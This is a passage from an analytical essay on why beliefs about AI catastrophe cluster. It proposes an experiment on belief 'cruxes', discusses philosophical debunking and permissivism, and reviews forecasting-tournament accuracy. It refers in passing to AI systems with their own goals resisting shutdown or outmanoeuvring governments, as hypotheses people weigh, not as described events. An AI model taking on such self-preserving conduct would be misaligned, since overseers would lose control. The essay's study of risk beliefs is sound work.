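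The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from other influences. People may have reported a higher number because they had just listened to a speaker who hoped they would, or because they had thought about the question for an hour. Surveying another group before and after a talk on a different subject would have shown how much answers change anyway. About 180 people attended, and the analysis covers the 89 whom Kestin and Soares could match across both surveys. Those who left early or skipped the second survey may have been less impressed.

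The more serious problem for deciding between inference and dispositions is that the survey didn't ask about each crux separately. Even with a control group, the study could not have separated the effects of the individual arguments, because the speaker argued for the whole case at once.

### An experiment on the AI cruxes

A better study would try to move one crux at a time. Two weeks beforehand, participants would answer the 16 statements on the cruxes, along with questions on trust in arguments, threat outlook and several unrelated subjects. Researchers would then assign them at random to one of six groups:

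- Four groups would each read evidence on one crux.
- One would read about multi-step arguments that failed in medicine and economics, with no mention of AI.
- One would read an article on an unrelated subject, as a control.

All the evidence should be true, and each text should bear on only one crux. Instrumental convergence would be a bad choice, because it bears on both goals and the off switch. A text on the off switch could describe how reliably engineers can cut power to a data centre, without discussing what goals an AI might have. One on timing could cover the supply of computer chips. Independent judges would read every text and mark which cruxes it bears on, and the researchers would discard any that bore on more than one.

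Researchers should write two different texts for each crux. If people infer a second belief from the first, the second should change in proportion to the first, whichever text they read. If one text changes the second belief much more than the other does for the same change in the first, that text probably contains direct evidence about the second belief.

The accounts predict different results. The table assumes that all four beliefs correlate at .50 and that each text shifts the belief it targets by .30 standard deviations.

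| Text | Inference from goals to the other cruxes | Mutual influence among all four | Trust in arguments as the only cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| On AI's goals | Off switch moves by .15, goals by .30 | Off switch moves by .07, goals by .30 | Only goals move |
| On the off switch | Only the off switch moves | Goals move by .07, off switch by .30 | Only the off switch moves |
| On failed arguments | No crux moves | No crux moves | All four cruxes move by .21, and so do unrelated beliefs that rest on long arguments |

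The figure for mutual influence comes from the network with weights of .16. It is less than half the figure for one-way inference because the direct link between two beliefs in the network produces only part of their correlation. A network could therefore explain the whole pattern even if the effect on other beliefs is small.

The text on failed arguments is the hardest to get right, because a lasting trait may not change in ten minutes. If it doesn't, the last row would not be evidence about the cause. The scores from the first session are a second check, because trust in arguments should predict all four cruxes if it causes them.

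Participants would answer again a month later, because persuasion often fades. Both times, half of each group should see only the questions on cruxes that their text did not address. Answering all the questions on one page encourages people to make their views more consistent, as Coppock and Green's experiment on inconsistency suggests.

Detecting a shift of .15 takes about 250 people per group, and detecting .07 takes about 1,150. These figures assume that answers in the two sessions correlate at .80, as the German students' scores on ATTARI-12 did. Six groups of 1,150 would require 6,900 members of the public, about half as many as Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed. The study would also need a separate sample of experts, who may reason from one crux to another more than the public does. Two groups of 250, one reading about goals and the other serving as a control, would be enough to detect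 one-way inference. Recruiting 500 experts is feasible, since the 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares took their main question from reached 2,778 AI researchers.

The results would also show how much of the correlation each account explains. Suppose experts' beliefs about goals and the off switch correlate at .56, and the text on goals moves the belief about the off switch 30% as much as the belief about goals. If influence runs only from goals to the off switch, inference accounts for .30 of the .56. The remaining .26 comes from shared causes and the wording of the questions, and researchers could then estimate how much of it the dispositions measured in the first session explain.

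## Does a shared disposition discredit the beliefs it produces?

If an experiment of this kind found that one disposition explains most of the pattern, each side could use the finding against the other. Sceptics could say that people fear AI only because they get carried away by clever arguments, and worried people could say that sceptics are calm only because they can't take anything unfamiliar seriously. Both would be debunking arguments, which attack a belief by explaining where it came from without addressing the reasons for it.

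The argument is strongest against people who are reassured by how well their beliefs fit together. Someone may conclude that AI will arrive soon, have its own goals, resist being switched off and outmanoeuvre governments, and feel that these four conclusions support one another. But if a trait would have led them to all four whatever the evidence, the fit between the conclusions is not evidence for any of them.

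Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much a disposition takes away. Suppose a careful judge accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If such a judge accepts four unrelated claims, the odds that all four are true, as opposed to all four being false, rise by a factor of (.8/.2)⁴, or 256. Now suppose there is a probability $d$ that the person has a disposition to accept all four regardless. The factor becomes

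$$\frac{d + (1-d)(.8)^4}{d + (1-d)(.2)^4}$$

When $d$ is .1, the factor drops from 256 to 4.6. When $d$ is .5, it is 1.4, and when $d$ is 1, the person's opinion is no evidence.

Someone who rejects all four claims can't have this disposition, so their rejection still counts fully as evidence. In general, an opinion that goes against a person's temperament is better evidence than one that goes with it. A lifelong worrier who has studied AI and feels relaxed about it tells us more than a lifelong optimist who feels the same.

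### When the cause of a belief matters

Every belief has a cause, and many causes do not discredit the beliefs they produce. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that his name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it.

Some influences on a belief do not bear on whether it is true. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, calls these irrelevant. The philosopher G. A. Cohen worried about such an influence on himself. He chose Oxford over Harvard in 1961, and later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements true by meaning alone ("all bachelors are unmarried") and statements that depend on facts. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments.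 Cohen's choice of university was no reason to think the distinction sound.

If every irrelevant influence discredited a belief, people would have to give up most of what they think about politics, morality and religion. But ignoring all such influences would be just as unreasonable. If you learned that someone had hypnotised you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt that belief, even if it happened to be right.

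Vavova separates the two kinds of case with a thought experiment. You read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients and become convinced that it works. Then the experimenters tell you that they showed half of the participants hidden cues that made them misread the data. You can't use your belief that pet therapy works as evidence that you were in the other half. The experimenters, who saw no cues, might also be wrong, as anyone might, but you have evidence that there was a 50% chance you were misled.

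A person should become less confident when they have a good independent reason to think they are mistaken, meaning one that does not rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. Vavova rejects the stricter demand that people prove their reliability before trusting any belief. Nobody could meet it, because they would have to set aside everything they know.

A worried researcher therefore doesn't need to give up their view just because a calmer person would have reached a different one. To do so, they would need a reason, apart from the arguments about AI, to think their temperament leads to mistakes on this kind of question. But a student who could just as easily have joined an AI safety fellowship as a laboratory where nobody discusses catastrophe is in much the same position as Cohen. If the two places seem equally good at finding the truth, and their members reliably reach opposite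 views, the student has a reason for doubt whichever they joined. That reason disappears if they learn, say, that one place has a charismatic leader whom students seldom contradict and the other does not.

According to Vavova, White thinks the worry in cases like Cohen's comes from disagreement, not from the influence itself. But beliefs can be just as suspect when everyone shares them. If a dictator brainwashed a whole country, everyone would agree, but their beliefs would still be unreliable. Agreement among AI experts about catastrophe would have the same problem if it came from recruiting people of one temperament.

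### Could one side be wrong about everything?

Political beliefs pose a harder version of the challenge. Joshi's *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* lists nine issues in American politics, including abortion, carbon taxes, the minimum wage and gun control. A position on one doesn't commit anyone to a position on the others, yet in a sample of 406 people, a single left–right dimension explained 44% of the variation in answers.

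Partisans who think their own side is right about all nine must also think the other side is wrong about all nine. Ignorance alone wouldn't explain that, since someone who guesses the answers to a yes-or-no physics test gets about half of them right. To get nearly all of them wrong, they would need a reliable way of finding false answers. Joshi finds it more plausible that neither side is right about everything, and concludes that both should be less confident.

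The challenge is weaker against beliefs about AI, because the cruxes are related. In one of Joshi's examples, an engineer planning a moon landing believes that gravity there is 2.62 metres per second squared when it is 1.62, and so gets one calculation after another wrong. Similarly, four of the conflicts between LeCun and Yampolskiy followed from their disagreement about how superintelligence will emerge. Whoever is wrong about that could easily be wrong about the other four.

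Joshi accepts that there is no special problem when one principle underlies all of a side's positions. If the positions rest on five separate principles, though, someone who holds them has to explain why the other side is wrong about all five. The challenge is therefore stronger against people who fear AI, nuclear war and engineered disease, unless a belief about how well humanity coordinates connects the three fears.

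In *The Rational Partisan*, Hedden denies that clusters of beliefs are suspicious even when the questions are unrelated. In his model, everyone has the same better-than-even chance of answering each question correctly. Some people think for themselves, and the rest copy all the answers of a randomly chosen leader.

An independent thinker with a 60% chance of being right on each of four questions gets all four right 13% of the time, gets any particular combination with one mistake 9% of the time, and gets all four wrong 3% of the time. The independent thinkers therefore cluster around the truth, while the followers cluster around whatever their leaders think. If there are two clusters and you are in the middle of one, but can't tell which kind it is, your chance of being right about all four questions rises from 13% to about 50%.

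But this doesn't help much on the questions that divide the clusters. Hedden calculates that your confidence on each of those should fall from 60% to about 50%. To justify more confidence, you need evidence that distinguishes your cluster from the other one, such as the arguments on the question itself or your memory of having worked out the answer without copying anyone.

How much answers vary within a cluster may also help show whether people copied their beliefs, since people who copy a leader exactly give identical answers, while independent thinkers make different mistakes. At least a fifth of the experts in Field's survey agreed both that people overstate the risks and that researchers should be concerned about them, which looks more like varied opinion than copying. But Hedden acknowledges that followers who copy imperfectly would also give varied answers.

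The model also assumes that independent thinkers do better than chance and that their mistakes are unrelated. Nobody can check whether anyone does better than chance on questions about human extinction, and a shared disposition would make their mistakes related.

### What agreement among people is worth

Related mistakes make agreement among experts worth less than the number of experts suggests. Suppose $n$ people estimate the same thing, each with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors correlate at $\rho$. The error of their average has the variance

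$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1 + (n-1)\rho)}{n}$$

An average of $m$ independent estimates would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the group is worth:

$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If five people share an outlook that makes their errors correlate at .6, their judgments provide as much evidence as 5/(1 + 4 × .6), or about 1.5, independent ones. Even a thousand people with that outlook would provide less evidence than two independent judgments. Adding one person whose errors are unrelated to those of the original five would raise their total to about 2.5.

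People can also make agreement look stronger by listening to one another. The online essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* gives an example in which Adam assigns a claim a probability of .8, while Beatrice and Charlie each start at .4. Beatrice moves to .6 after hearing Adam's estimate. Charlie then averages Adam's .8, Beatrice's .6 and his own .4 to get .6, without noticing that Beatrice's figure is already an average of hers and Adam's. A survey of the three would find an average of .67, although their original estimates average .53. The essay recommends separating the estimate a person makes from the evidence alone from the one they hold after considering other people's views. Someone comparing estimates of P(doom) needs to know which kind each person is giving.

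These calculations apply to both sceptics and worried people. In the adversarial collaboration, most of the sceptics had learned their methods in forecasting competitions, and most of the worried participants moved in circles close to AI safety. If both sides should discount the agreement within their own group, each should presumably move towards the other, but it isn't obvious how far. Halfway between 20% and 0.12% is about 10% if you average the probabilities and 1.7% if you average the logarithms of the odds.

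Sceptics may object that someone who sets both views aside should start from the very low probability of any unprecedented event. But that gives past events priority over theory, and the two sides disagree partly about how much priority past events deserve.

### Can reasonable people simply differ?

A person may accept that temperament shaped their beliefs and still deny that they have done anything wrong. In his 1896 essay "The Will to Believe", the philosopher William James pointed out that believing truths and avoiding errors are different aims. Someone who mainly fears error will believe very little, while someone who mainly fears missing a truth will believe sooner and make more mistakes. James thought evidence couldn't settle how to balance the two aims, so temperament had to.

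The trade-off is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that believing a truth is worth $t$ and believing a falsehood costs $e$. Believing a claim with probability $p$ is then worthwhile when $pt > (1-p)e$, which means when

$$p > \frac{e}{e+t}$$

Suppose two people both think there is a 60% chance that AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation. One thinks a false belief is as bad as a true one is good, so their threshold for belief is 50% and they believe the claim. The other thinks a false belief is three times as bad as a true one is good, so their threshold is 75% and they suspend judgment. In a survey, one might tick "agree" and the other "neutral" without either having made a mistake.

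James's point applies better to yes-or-no beliefs than to probabilities. Under the usual scoring rules for forecasts, people expect their best score when they report the probability they actually hold, however much they fear error. So fear of error is not a reason to report 0.12% instead of 20%.

A broader defence is permissivism, the claim that one body of evidence sometimes allows more than one rational conclusion. In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) asks how many ravens, all of them black, someone must see before it is rational to believe that all ravens are black. If each body of evidence allowed only one rational response, there would have to be an exact number, such as 28, and it is hard to see why 28 ravens would be enough when 27 were not.

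On Schoenfield's account, people differ in their "epistemic standards", their ways of turning evidence into beliefs. Each person thinks their own standards are a good way to reach the truth, so they don't regard them as arbitrary. If the evidence permits both belief and disbelief, someone who learns that their upbringing led them to one of the two doesn't need to lose much confidence in it.

The standard for how much weight to give a long argument seems to be of this kind. Nobody can say exactly how many theories a person must have seen fail before they should give the next one a weight of .2 rather than .3. So two reasonable people could come away from the same debate about AI with somewhat different estimates.

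But permissivism defends people's beliefs only while they follow their own standards. Vavova points out that bias or wishful thinking can lead people to break those standards, and that an irrelevant influence can be evidence that they have. In the adversarial collaboration, a sceptic who distrusted speculation but accepted a speculative argument that AI would absorb human values would have broken their own standards. A worried participant who cited the extinction of other species but dismissed the record of past technologies without giving a reason would have done the same.

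This also doesn't mean that every standard is rational. 20% is more than 160 times 0.12%, and some of the standards that could produce a gap that large may be unreasonable. Evidence about how well a standard performs can also give people a reason to revise it.

### Which dispositions can a person defend?

Party loyalty is the hardest disposition to defend, because a party's position on AI depends heavily on its coalition and its rivals. Joshi quotes an experiment by Geoffrey Cohen in which people's views of a social policy depended almost entirely on their party's position. Participants denied that their party had influenced them, though they thought it influenced other people.

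*How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) argues that partisans may trust their own side because they infer that its members are more likely to be right, not because they value membership over accuracy. That inference needs support beyond the partisan's own agreement with the party. A partisan who judges the party reliable because they agree with it resembles the parent in Joshi's example who tries to prove that their child is the cutest in the world by saying, "But just look at my two-year-old".

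The parties recently switched places on which worries more about AI, even though both had access to the same news. This is further evidence against using party as a guide to the truth. A person who followed either party would have become more or less worried relative to the other party's followers for reasons that had little to do with AI. But party matters little for beliefs about extinction.

Caution is easy to defend as a guide to action, but it is not a reason to raise a probability. A cautious person who notices that their P(doom) rises whenever they picture the catastrophe should correct for this, because picturing an outcome is not evidence that it will happen. Caution can still lead to the truth indirectly, by prompting people to gather more evidence. A cautious engineer tests more parts than a bold one, and any faults found are real evidence, but the results are a fair sample only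 if the engineer also records the parts that passed.

A threat outlook is like a starting estimate, which can be right or wrong. Suppose one person begins by thinking that 10% of powerful new technologies lead to disaster, and another thinks 1% do. Both then see evidence that is five times as likely if AI will lead to disaster as if it won't. If both reason correctly, the first will put the chance of disaster from AI at about 36% and the second at about 5%.

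Joshi discusses a similar trait, negativity bias, the tendency to give more weight to bad things than good ones. This bias helps people notice real threats if the world is dangerous, but leads to wasteful precautions if it is safe. To show that a gloomy person is mistaken about AI, a critic therefore has to show that the world is safer than that person thinks. Gloomy and optimistic people can both check how well their outlook predicted smaller dangers. Someone who expected ten disasters in the past decade and saw one has an independent reason to be less gloomy about AI.

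Trust in institutions rests partly on evidence, since governments and companies have records. Relying on institutions can also be the best policy for people who lack the time to study AI. Hedden notes that following a leader can be rationally required if the leader is more likely than the follower to be right. Whether a person's trust tracks the truth depends on whether it responds to what the institution does. If an AI company hides a serious safety failure, someone who trusted the company because of its record will trust it less after finding out, and will probably raise their P(doom). Someone who keeps trusting the company after every such discovery, or keeps distrusting it after every success, is relying on a disposition unconnected to the company's behaviour.

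### Trust in arguments and the tournament's results

Trust in arguments is justified to the extent that it has been accurate, whether it comes from temperament or training. A comment in the online discussion *Ingroup deference* suggests that effective altruists were temperamentally open to "sci-fi possibilities" before thinking much about them, and that more and more of these possibilities have since come true, so other people should defer to them more. A good track record is a reason to defer, but this argument counts only the successes. Someone who takes every strange prediction seriously will be right whenever one comes true, so their false alarms matter too.

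Distrust of arguments can also come from experience. Schoenfield discusses the philosopher Alvin Goldman's suggestion that jurors who hear the same case may reasonably disagree because their lives have given them different evidence. A superforecaster who has watched many confident theories fail brings that kind of evidence to the debate about AI.

Some forecasts from the 2022 tournament can now be checked to see who had the better guide. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a report by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores participants on 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. The institute's summary of the report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, lists the probabilities each group gave to four results in AI. Three are scores on standard tests of language models: MATH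 (competition problems in mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
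| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 65. But all four are signs of the same thing, that language models improved quickly. If we discount them as we did the five judgments, again assuming a correlation of .6, the four results are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and the factor drops to between 4 and 5. This rough calculation suggests that the results favour the experts' view only moderately.

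These results affect how much to trust the outside view, because superforecasters usually start from base rates, such as how slowly the world tends to change. That base rate was the wrong one for forecasting AI abilities between 2022 and 2025, so anyone who relied on it has a reason to give it less weight when they next forecast AI progress.

On the climate questions, by contrast, superforecasters were closer than experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Both technologies progressed more slowly than even the superforecasters expected. A general preference for theory over precedent would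 have made forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Both rules are outside views, so the results don't discredit the outside view in general. They do show that the outside view depends heavily on choosing the right record, since "AI scores keep rising" and "the world changes slowly" lead to very different forecasts.

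Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so participants' errors must have been partly independent. But a median can't remove an error that everyone shares, and on AI both groups were wrong in the same direction.

None of this settles how likely a catastrophe is, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no link between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. The most and least worried participants also made similar short-range forecasts about AI, so most of the outcomes could not show which group was more accurate.

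Faster progress also bears directly on only one of the four cruxes. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. Raising that to 100% without changing their other beliefs would move their median P(doom) only from 0.12% to about 0.13%. For a larger change, they would have to revise their views on the other cruxes. Someone might reason, for instance, that faster progress leaves engineers less time to learn to control AI. But a model's score on a mathematics test is no evidence about whether it would resist being switched off, and little evidence about how hard it is to kill everyone.

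More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute can then test whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead differ from others in their views on extinction. A clear difference would be the first evidence from scored forecasts about whose disposition to trust on extinction risk.
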